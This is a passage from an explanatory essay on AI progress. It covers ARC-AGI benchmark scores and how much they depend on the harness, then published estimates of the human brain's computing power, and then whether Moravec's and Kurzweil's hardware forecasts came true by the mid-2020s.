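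Scores then depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs the same setup for everyone.

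ARC Prize has since reported both kinds of result. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with Faisal's. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

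| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard | ARC-AGI-3, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

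Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different tests. On the same harness, scores rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra in about eight weeks. Astra's 99.9%, which it scored with an adapter, seems fairer for a comparison with people, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The adapter gives no hints about the games. It matters more than how long the model reasons, since Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to none.

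These results are evidence against the claim that language models can't handle new problems. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure. Astra also invented a compact notation for the objects and rules of each game, which looks much like the symbolic reasoning that Marcus considers missing.

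There are still reasons for caution. The format had been public since March, and outsiders cannot easily check how much Astra trained on similar games. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that researchers doubt whether scores obtained with special software show general ability. Faisal writes that ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027, on inventing ideas rather than applying known ones.

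### A new idea, or a new way to spend compute?

Chollet can accept all these scores and still say that he was right about scaling. On this reading, bigger language models made almost no progress on his puzzles until researchers tried a new idea, training models to reason. ARC Prize (2025) ranked reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models, and thought general intelligence would need more new ideas.

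Small systems provide some of the best evidence for this reading. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming GPU. It scored 44% on the public puzzles, where GPT-4o had scored less than 10%. At the card's rated speed, the training used roughly as much compute as AlexNet's did in 2012, or about a forty-millionth of GPT-4's. The program only solves these puzzles, and it scored just 7% on ARC-AGI-2, but it shows that more computing power was not the only way to make progress on ARC-AGI-1.

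Reasoning training can also be read as mainly a new way to use compute. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and researchers had known since about 2021 that language models do better when they write out their working. The difference was that laboratories put far more compute into both. The o3 result gives this reading some support, since the last 12 points took 172 times as much compute. It is also hard to see what result could count against Chollet's view if he treats each successful way of using compute as a new idea.

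One test of these readings is whether reasoning training would have worked on earlier models. It probably would have done little for GPT-3, which solved too few hard problems to learn from its successes. DeepSeek's experiments support this. A procedure similar to the one that raised its 671-billion-weight model to 71% on AIME raised a 32-billion-weight model to only 47%. The smaller model reached 73% when DeepSeek instead trained it on worked solutions from a larger reasoning model, so it was evidently large enough to have the skill but needed the larger model's solutions to learn it.

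## How much computation does a human brain perform?

Nobody has measured the brain's computing power. Moravec estimated it at 10¹⁴ instructions a second and Kurzweil at 10¹⁶ calculations a second. AI Impacts (2015) lists published estimates as high as 10²⁸ FLOP/s, though it cautions that some do not look credible.

The range is so wide partly because the question is ambiguous. FLOPs are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, whereas brain cells exchange electrical and chemical signals. Every estimate is therefore about a machine that would reproduce something the brain does. Researchers disagree about whether that machine has to reproduce the brain's abilities, the signals that pass between its neurons, or the chemistry inside each neuron.

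The most detailed attempt to answer this question is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. No definite number of bricks is "equivalent" to the steel bridge, but a builder can still ask how many would be enough for a bridge that does the same job.

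Carlsmith therefore looked for a computing speed that would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can perform, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week. The machine does not have to work like a brain or be conscious. This speed may be far more than the minimum, because other methods might do the same tasks with less computation. He assumed that the right software exists and that the machine has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its arithmetic circuits busy.

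### Counting signals between neurons

Most estimates come from counting signals. When a neuron fires, a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels along a fibre to the neuron's synapses, where it slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons on the other side. If a neuron's voltage gets high enough, that neuron fires too. The estimate is then

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike.

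These are Carlsmith's low and high inputs.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Result | 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |

Neurons fire less often than many people expect, and the brain's energy supply limits the rate. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that this supply can sustain an average of only 0.16 spikes a second per neuron in the cortex. At an average of 1.8, these neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Several older estimates assumed that all neurons fire more than 100 times a second, a rate that some can reach. Recordings may have led researchers to overestimate firing rates because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire.

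Kurzweil's 1999 estimate assumed 200 calculations a second at each of 10¹⁴ connections, or 2 × 10¹⁶ a second in total. With Carlsmith's firing rates and one calculation per spike, the same method gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ a second.

The low figure of one FLOP per spike comes from treating each spike as a single addition, in which the strength of the synapse changes the voltage of the receiving neuron. The addition does not have to be precise. One study found that a synapse can store at least 4.7 bits, and Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. In a real neuron, the effect of a spike also rises and fades over time, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP to model this. The high figure of 100 FLOP covers this and leaves room for other complications.

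A program also has to work out when each neuron fires, and it may have to check many times a second even if no signal has arrived. The cost depends on the model of the neuron:

- A rectified linear unit, the simple unit used in AlexNet, needs about 100 FLOP/s if the program updates it 100 times a second. For 100 billion neurons, that makes 10¹³ FLOP/s.
- A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich reproduces many firing patterns of real neurons for 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain.
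- The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic description of the electrical currents that produce a spike, need about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10¹⁷ for the brain.

Carlsmith thought the third model was probably more detailed than necessary. His allowance for learning, at most 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, also falls in the same range. Some changes involved in learning are so slow that a program could model them with little computation. In adult mice, for example, only 3% to 5% of the tiny outgrowths where many synapses sit appear or disappear in two weeks.

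Carlsmith explains that he did not work out these ranges independently, so their agreement does not confirm them. He started with one FLOP per spike and checked whether a further factor of 10 to 100 would cover the other processes. Most earlier estimates of this kind use the same basic approach, and if that approach is wrong, they are all wrong. They range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷, mainly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates.

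The most important assumption is that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. A program that updates every synapse every millisecond needs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, even at one FLOP per update. That is at least a thousand times as much as the same model needs if it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives.

### Comparing the brain with artificial networks

Another approach is to find an artificial system that already does part of the brain's job and scale up, as Moravec did with the retina. Artificial vision networks offer a more recent comparison. A 152-layer network with residual connections uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a photograph. Suppose that a person can recognise ten pictures a second and that this occupies 1% of the brain. The whole brain would then be worth

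10¹⁰ FLOP × 10 pictures a second × 100 = 10¹³ FLOP/s.

If the task occupies only 0.1% of the brain, the answer is 10¹⁴. Both percentages are illustrative, and nobody knows the right one. The visual cortex also does much more than name the object in a photograph. It helps people judge distance, follow movement and reach for a cup. A network that did all of this would presumably need more computation.

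Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made comparisons of this kind in 2019 with networks for vision, speech recognition and translation. He concluded that machines running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity", according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. Comparing several abilities helps, since an unusual brain region would distort only one comparison. But the tasks were all narrow, and the argument assumes that planning or abstract thought needs no more computation per unit of brain than these tasks do.

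Carlsmith gave this method less weight than counting signals. He took the results for the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is not far too low. Deep networks that predict the signals of individual retinal cells suggest higher numbers, since they use at least 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. With about a million output cells, that makes 10¹³ FLOP/s for one retina, ten thousand times Moravec's figure. However, these networks are built to reproduce every cell's output, while Moravec's programs only had to find edges and movement in a picture.

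### What 20 watts allows

The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb, and physics limits what any device can do with that. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of energy as heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature, about 310 kelvin in a living body. The minimum is therefore about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, which gives

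20 joules a second ÷ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits erased a second.

A calculation by Sandberg that Carlsmith cites gives 1.6 × 10²², which is too high because it uses an energy per bit less than half the correct value. Correcting this makes little difference, since estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

This is a limit on erased bits, and turning it into a limit on FLOP/s requires another assumption. A computer might need many operations to reproduce one physical event in the brain, just as simulating the splash of a raindrop takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Carlsmith did not think the argument was conclusive, but he considered it unlikely that a machine would need more FLOP/s than the limit suggests, and some of the experts he consulted were quite confident that it would not.

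The brain probably operates far below the limit. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy for the information they handle. Dividing the limit by those factors gives roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits a second, close to the range from counting spikes. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because the calculation is based on energy rather than the number of synapses.

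### Communication instead of arithmetic

AI Impacts compared brains and computers by how fast they pass messages. Its measure, traversed edges per second (TEPS), comes from a test of supercomputers. The test represents data as a large network of points joined by edges and measures how many edges the machine can follow each second. The equivalent in a brain is a spike crossing a synapse. A brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

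The computers that AI Impacts examined had roughly 500 FLOP/s per TEPS (traversed edge per second). If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform between 0.9 × 10¹⁶ and 33.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) uses this range but notes that the range doesn't account for uncertainty about the method itself.

Such doubt is justified. The method is not independent of Carlsmith's, because it starts from the same count of spikes. It differs mainly in allowing about 500 FLOP per spike instead of 1 to 100, and the 500 comes entirely from the design of supercomputers. AI Impacts did not investigate whether brains have a similar ratio of computation to communication. Computer chips are much better at arithmetic than at moving data, whereas a neuron has thousands of direct connections. If the brain devotes a larger share of its resources to communication than a supercomputer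 does, the estimate is too high.

### Is a single neuron a deep network?

The best-known evidence for a much higher figure comes from a study of one type of cell. A neuron receives most of its signals on branching fibres called dendrites. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, and signals that arrive close together on the same branch can strengthen each other. Simple models leave this out and treat dendrites as wires that carry every signal to the cell body, where the neuron adds them up.

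Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure how complicated a single neuron's computation is. They fed random patterns of input to a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict its output one millisecond at a time. To do this accurately, they needed a network with seven layers of 128 units each. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from these receptors, whose effect on the cell depends on the local voltage and lasts unusually long. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Neuron* in 2021.

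ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the researchers' institute in Jerusalem, equates one cortical neuron to 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons. Simulating it takes far more than 900 operations per second, because each artificial unit combines thousands of numbers and the program recalculates it every millisecond. Each of the 128 units in the first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 milliseconds, so that layer takes 5.7 million multiplications per update. The other six layers take another 3.4 million. Including additions, one neuron takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and 100 billion neurons take about 2 × 10²¹, or two million times Carlsmith's central figure.

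A smaller network might do as well. Beniaguev and his co-authors regarded their network as an upper limit and released their data so that others could look for something simpler. They also required it to predict the exact millisecond of each spike and the voltage between spikes, and the brain may not need such precision. They compared the network with a computer model of a neuron, and a real neuron could be more complicated than that model or easier to summarise.

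It also doesn't follow that a neuron can do whatever the network can. A hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. A good test, which the researchers proposed, would be to teach a single living neuron a task that such a network can perform, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, that would be strong evidence for the higher estimates. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that it would.

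Anatomy also gives a reason to think that dendrites should not add much computation. They branch like a tree, so each signal passes along only one path to the cell body. Suppose a simple neuron model adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and uses 10 more to compute its output, for a total of 1,010. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own 10-FLOP calculation, raises the total only to 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total would rise only about elevenfold.

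The argument is weaker if the program has to recalculate every branch each millisecond. Real neurons receive signals so rarely that the branches could then account for most of the computation and increase the total a hundredfold or more. Carlsmith thought dendrites were probably the largest source of uncertainty in how much computation it takes to work out when neurons fire. But he did not treat a single unpublished study as strong evidence on its own.

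### Noise and redundancy

The estimates may be too high because the brain is unreliable. A spike that arrives at a synapse often fails to release any chemical signal, which is probably why the brain uses many neurons to represent the same quantity. A digital computer could store that quantity once. Recordings partly support this. According to a 2017 study by Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar, the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. If a program could calculate those ten quantities directly, it would need much less than one operation per spike. Carlsmith said this was the first thing he would investigate if he had more time.

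The exact timing of spikes may not matter much either. In a large simulation by Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, changing one spike among millions reorganised the whole network's firing within half a second. Real brains keep working despite constant disturbances like this, so they can hardly depend on every spike arriving at an exact time. Exact timing does matter in some cases, such as the owl's hearing, which detects time differences of less than ten millionths of a second.

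Counting a computer chip's parts can lead to a large overestimate of its computing power. Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, each of which can switch about 10⁹ times a second. It performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Counting one FLOP per transistor switch would give 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is far too high because one multiplication takes very many transistors. If neurons are like transistors in this respect, estimates from counting spikes could also be far too high. But nobody knows how many neurons it takes to do one useful step of the brain's work, so we can't calculate a correction.

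The cerebellum is a weaker reason to lower the estimate. It contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and some of the few people born without one reportedly have nearly normal intelligence. That does not justify cutting the estimate by 80%, because the cerebellum makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass and uses less than a tenth of its energy, and people without one often have trouble controlling their movements. A machine that could do everything a brain does would have to replicate whatever the cerebellum contributes to tasks like surgery and handwriting.

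### How confident was Carlsmith?

Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. The 10¹⁵ figure is an uncertain estimate, though people often quote it as if it were a measurement of the brain. He found a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, and "more likely than not" could leave almost an even chance that 10¹⁵ is too little.

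He acknowledged that his training was in philosophy and that he relied heavily on conversations with more than 30 experts, who were not a representative sample. He suspected that the way he found them favoured people with lower estimates. Some experts started with simple models and asked for evidence that more detail was needed, while others started with the brain's full complexity and asked for evidence that any of it could be left out. Researchers can't yet settle which starting point is right, because they don't know what most of the brain's circuits are for.

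Better data might not be enough to settle how much computation the brain performs. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and interfere with every transistor, yet the methods did not reveal how the chip processes information. This result is a reason to give wide ranges, and it applies to low estimates as much as to high ones.

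### Emulating a brain takes more

Some estimates, like Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁹, are higher because they are for imitating a particular brain, not just matching its abilities. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 roadmap from Oxford University, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked what it would take to copy a brain into a computer. In a 2025 report on the state of this research, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues define an emulation as a model that matches the brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail. An emulation of someone doing multiplication would have to go through the same internal steps as the person, including the hesitations and mistakes.

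Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimated how much computation it would take to emulate a brain at several levels of detail. Most participants at a workshop on the subject thought the right level lay between the first and last rows of the table. Grace reproduces the roadmap's forecasts of when a million dollars would buy enough hardware. The earlier years come from extending the price trend for supercomputers, and the later ones from extending the trend for ordinary computers.

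| Level of detail | What the program tracks | FLOP/s | Affordable for a million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires and how strongly it affects others | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical currents in the different parts of each neuron | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals inside the cells as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |

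The first figure may be too low, judging by the roadmap's own method. Carlsmith noticed that 10¹⁵ elements, at 10 FLOP each and 1,000 updates a second, come to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's highest estimate was 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for tracking the random behaviour of single molecules.

The estimates for the two most detailed levels in the table exceed the 7 × 10²¹ bits a second that a 20-watt brain could erase. If one FLOP can do at least the work of one bit erasure, most of the arithmetic at those levels must simulate the brain's physics and chemistry, which a machine with different hardware would not need to do to have the same abilities. The estimates could still be right for emulation, because nobody knows in advance which chemical details affect a particular person's thoughts.

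Besides speed, an emulation needs data from one particular brain. Somebody has to find out which neurons connect and how strong each connection is, which the forum essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares to knowing an artificial network's weights. A machine that only has to match human abilities can instead learn its weights from text or pictures.

### What large simulations leave out

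Very large simulations of brain tissue provide another set of estimates. A group at IBM calculated in 2009 that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Henry Markram, who led the European Human Brain Project in its early years, also estimated about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation. In a 2018 talk, he estimated that simulating every molecule in real time would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s.

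Memory can limit a brain simulation before processing speed does. Izhikevich reported that storing the strengths of all the synapses in his brain-sized simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the network's anatomy at every time step.

Larger computers have since made more detail possible. In 2025 the Allen Institute and its Japanese partners simulated a whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. A human brain has about ten thousand times as many neurons. The simulation also left out the rest of the mouse's brain and its body.

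A simulation can have as many neurons as a brain without having the brain's abilities. Modellers usually have to fill in most connections from averages, because nobody has measured the strength of every synapse in a mammal's brain. Many simulations also leave out learning and the slower chemical signals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. A simulation's speed shows how much computation the chosen model needs, but not whether the model could recognise a face or find food.

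Simulating a nervous system takes more than computing power, as the roundworm *C. elegans* shows. The worm has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. An ordinary computer has ample power to simulate a network of that size. But in 2020 Stephen Larson, who worked on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of its behaviour. The models fell short because researchers did not know enough about how the worm's neurons work.

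The estimates relevant to Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts are those of the computing power needed to match human abilities. Most fall between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and both men's figures are within that range. Grace converts Moravec's 100 million MIPS to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, using a relationship between the two measures that Sandberg and Bostrom found in real computers. Most of the higher figures in the table are for reproducing more of the brain.

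| Source | Method | FLOP/s | What the machine would reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, converted by Grace | Scaling up from the retina | 3 × 10¹³ | Human abilities, with efficient software |
| Drexler | Comparison with AI systems | 10¹⁵ or less | Human abilities, judging by a few narrow tasks |
| Carlsmith | Mainly counting signals | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, central figure 10¹⁵ | Any cognitive task a brain can perform |
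| Kurzweil (2005) | Scaling up from brain regions | 10¹⁶ | Human abilities |
| AI Impacts | Traversed edges per second | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | The brain's rate of communication, with a computer's share of arithmetic |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Counting signals, 1,000 calculations each | 10¹⁹ | One person's memories and personality |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up by Carlsmith | Deep network for each neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | Every neuron's output, to the millisecond |
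| Landauer's principle | Energy limit at 20 watts | 7 × 10²¹, at one FLOP per erased bit | A rough upper limit for human abilities |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Simulating the brain's parts | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ | The internal workings of a particular brain |

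## Did hardware reach brain level by the mid-2020s?

Moravec and Kurzweil gave separate dates for brain-level hardware and human-level ability, so we can check the hardware dates on their own. Five figures for the brain's computing power cover most of the estimates: 10¹³ operations a second (Moravec in 1988, and the bottom of Carlsmith's range), 10¹⁴ (Moravec in 1998), 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure), 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil in 2005) and 10¹⁸ (Sandberg and Bostrom's simplest emulation). The table shows when three kinds of machine first reached each figure. The last column assumes a budget of $1,000 in 1998 dollars.

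| Operations a second | Fastest supercomputer (64-bit) | One data-centre chip | One consumer graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2002, Earth Simulator | 2016, P100 (32-bit) | 2016, Titan X (32-bit) |
| 10¹⁴ | 2005, BlueGene/L | 2017, V100 (16-bit); 2023, MI300X (32-bit) | 2018, RTX 2080 Ti (16-bit); 2025, RTX 5090 (32-bit) |
| 10¹⁵ | 2008, Roadrunner | 2020, A100 (4-bit); 2022, H100 (8-bit) | 2022, RTX 4090 (4-bit) |
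| 10¹⁶ | 2011, K computer | About 2025, Blackwell (4-bit) | Not yet |
| 10¹⁸ | 2022, Frontier | Not yet | Not yet |

The supercomputer dates come from TOP500, a ranking published twice a year since 1993. Owners submit their machine's measured speed on Linpack, a test that solves a very large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The Earth Simulator, a Japanese climate-modelling machine, passed 10¹³ operations a second with a speed of 35.86 trillion, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*. Its predecessor at No. 1, ASCI White, had a theoretical peak of 12.3 trillion in TOP500's *November 2002* list, so using theoretical peak instead of measured speed moves the date a year or two earlier.

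BlueGene/L reached 1.368 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) in TOP500's *June 2005* list. Roadrunner just passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the *June 2008* list, and the K computer reached ten times that in the *November 2011* list. Frontier reached 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in the *June 2022* list.

The speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled about every 14 months between the Earth Simulator and the K computer, and about every 19 months from the K computer to Frontier. The next doubling took four years. China's LineShine leads TOP500's June 2026 list with 2.2 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second.

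The chip and card dates are based on manufacturers' ratings, which are theoretical maximums, and exclude the mode that skips zeros. At lower precision, several of these dates are at least five years earlier.

Journalists have been announcing brain-level supercomputers for two decades. In November 2005, after an upgrade took BlueGene/L to 280.6 trillion operations a second, eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* described it as nearly three times as fast as the average human brain. That is right if a brain does 10¹⁴ operations a second, but by the estimate Kurzweil published the same year, BlueGene/L had only about 3% of a brain's speed.

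### Moravec's 1,000 dollars

Moravec expected 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, in home computers before 2030. A good test case is Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for video games that went on sale on 30 January 2025 for 1,999 dollars, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. That price is close to Moravec's limit of 1,000 dollars in 1998 money, which is about 2,230 dollars today according to *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, or about 1,950 dollars in January 2025 according to the official US consumer price index.

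NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 21,760 cores running at up to 2.41 billion cycles a second. In each cycle, a core can multiply two 32-bit numbers and add the result to a third, which manufacturers count as two operations:

21,760 cores × 2.41 billion cycles a second × 2 operations = 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

The card therefore beats Moravec's figure by 5%, five years ahead of his deadline, but only if a combined multiplication and addition counts as two operations. Moravec counted instructions, and the combination is a single instruction, so by his measure the card does 52 million MIPS, about half of what he required. The cores also work in groups of 32, and all the cores in a group have to carry out the same instruction at the same time. Moravec gave specialised machines much lower ratings for general computing. He credited Deep Blue with 3 million MIPS at chess but only about a thousand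 as a general-purpose computer. The card also needs a computer around it, which can easily add another 1,000 dollars to the cost.

Other adjustments favor Moravec's forecast. Grace converts his 100 million MIPS to only 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which Nvidia's $1,499 RTX 3090 passed in 2020. Using more accurate anatomy for the retina would lower the requirement to about a tenth of his published figure. Hardware seems to have met the forecast, probably between 2020 and 2025, though a strict count of instructions would put the date two or three years later.

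Moravec overestimated how fast computers would improve, but he got the date right because he allowed about a decade more than his assumed pace required. He thought performance was doubling every year, which would have taken AI programs from about 500 MIPS in 1998 to 100 million MIPS around 2016. Performance actually doubled every 18 months on average between that 500 MIPS and the RTX 5090's rated speed, and part of the gain came from replacing a general-purpose processor with a graphics chip.

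By 2026 the same money no longer bought a brain's worth of 32-bit computing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* found that the cheapest new RTX 5090 in the United States cost 4,999 dollars. The next card down, the RTX 5080, had risen from 999 to 1,549 dollars and is rated at only about 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months. A later Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*, reported that third-party sellers were asking as much as 9,500 dollars for the RTX 5090.

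Even at launch, the RTX 5090 was barely better value than the card before it. Its 32-bit speed was 27% higher than the RTX 4090's, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*, but it cost 25% more. The cards launched more than two years apart, yet both gave about 52 billion FLOP/s per dollar at their launch prices. At 5,000 dollars, the newer one gives 21 billion. Consumer cards have recently fallen well short of the long-run average that Epoch AI measured across chip generations, a doubling every two and a half years.

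Tom's Hardware blames AI companies, whose data centres have taken the memory and other components that consumer cards need. In Kurzweil's model, more spending on computing makes it cheaper, but in 2026 it made computing more expensive, at least for people buying one card. The shortage could be temporary, and the model may still hold over decades.

### Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ and the other forecasts

Kurzweil set a target a hundred times as high, and whether hardware meets it depends much more on the choice of number format. The next table uses the ratings in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*.

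| Arithmetic on the RTX 5090 | Operations a second | Compared with Moravec's 10¹⁴ | Compared with Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² | 2% | 0.02% |
| 32-bit | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ | 105% | 1% |
| 8-bit | 8.4 × 10¹⁴ | 8 times | 8% |
| 4-bit | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 17 times | 17% |
| 4-bit, skipping zeros | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 34 times | 34% |

Tom's Hardware gives the card's 8-bit speed as 1.7 × 10¹⁵, twice the figure here, apparently because it counts the mode that skips zeros.

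The 4-bit row is probably the fairest to Kurzweil, because he expected people to use chips designed for one repetitive kind of calculation. With 4-bit numbers, the card reaches a sixth of the speed he predicted for 2020 to 2025. It also costs more than the 1,000 dollars he specified in 2005 money, which was worth about 1,630 dollars when the card launched. If price-performance doubles every two and a half years, a card at this price will reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2031 with 4-bit numbers and about 2041 with 32-bit numbers. NVIDIA rates its Blackwell Ultra data-centre chip at 1.5 × 10¹⁶ with 4-bit numbers, but such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars.

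| Forecast | Date forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988): 10¹³ for 10 million dollars | Before 2010 | Met by 2004 |
| Moravec (1988): 10¹³ for 1,000 dollars | By 2030 | Met by 2016 |
| Moravec (1998): 10¹⁴ in the largest supercomputers | About 2008 | Met in 2005 |
| Moravec (1998): 10¹⁴ in home computers | Before 2030 | Met in 2025 by 32-bit rating and launch price |
| Kurzweil (1999): 2 × 10¹⁶ for 1,000 dollars | Around 2020 | Missed |
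| Kurzweil (2005): 10¹⁶ for 1,000 dollars | 2020 to 2025 | Missed, by a factor of six at 4 bits |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008): 10¹⁸ for a million dollars | 2019 or 2042 | Missed for 2019, open for 2042 |

Moravec's 1988 forecast for 1,000-dollar machines came true about fourteen years early, if graphics cards count. For the last row, a million dollars would have bought 500 RTX 5090s at launch in 2025, rated together at 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at 32 bits or 8 × 10¹⁷ at 4 bits. The 4-bit rating is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's figure, six years after their earlier date, but nobody knows whether 4 bits would be enough for an emulation.

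All the 1,000-dollar forecasts set a very low price for something that could do a person's job. AI Impacts instead asked when a brain's worth of computing would cost no more than a human worker. It assumed that a worker earns about 100 dollars an hour and that hardware runs day and night for three years, so the machine could cost up to about 2.6 million dollars. It estimated a brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the hardware would have to supply between 4 billion and 130 billion FLOP/s per dollar. In 2017 AI Impacts put the chance that this had already happened at 30%, with a 45% chance that it would happen by 2040.

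At its launch price, the RTX 5090 provided 52 billion FLOP/s per dollar at 32 bits, inside that range, and 420 billion at 8 bits, well above it. At 5,000 dollars, its 8-bit figure is still above the range. These figures leave out electricity and the rest of the machine, but those would have to cost several times as much as the cards to change the 8-bit result at the launch price. Hardware has therefore probably reached even Kurzweil's figure when measured against a worker's pay.

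### What the ratings leave out

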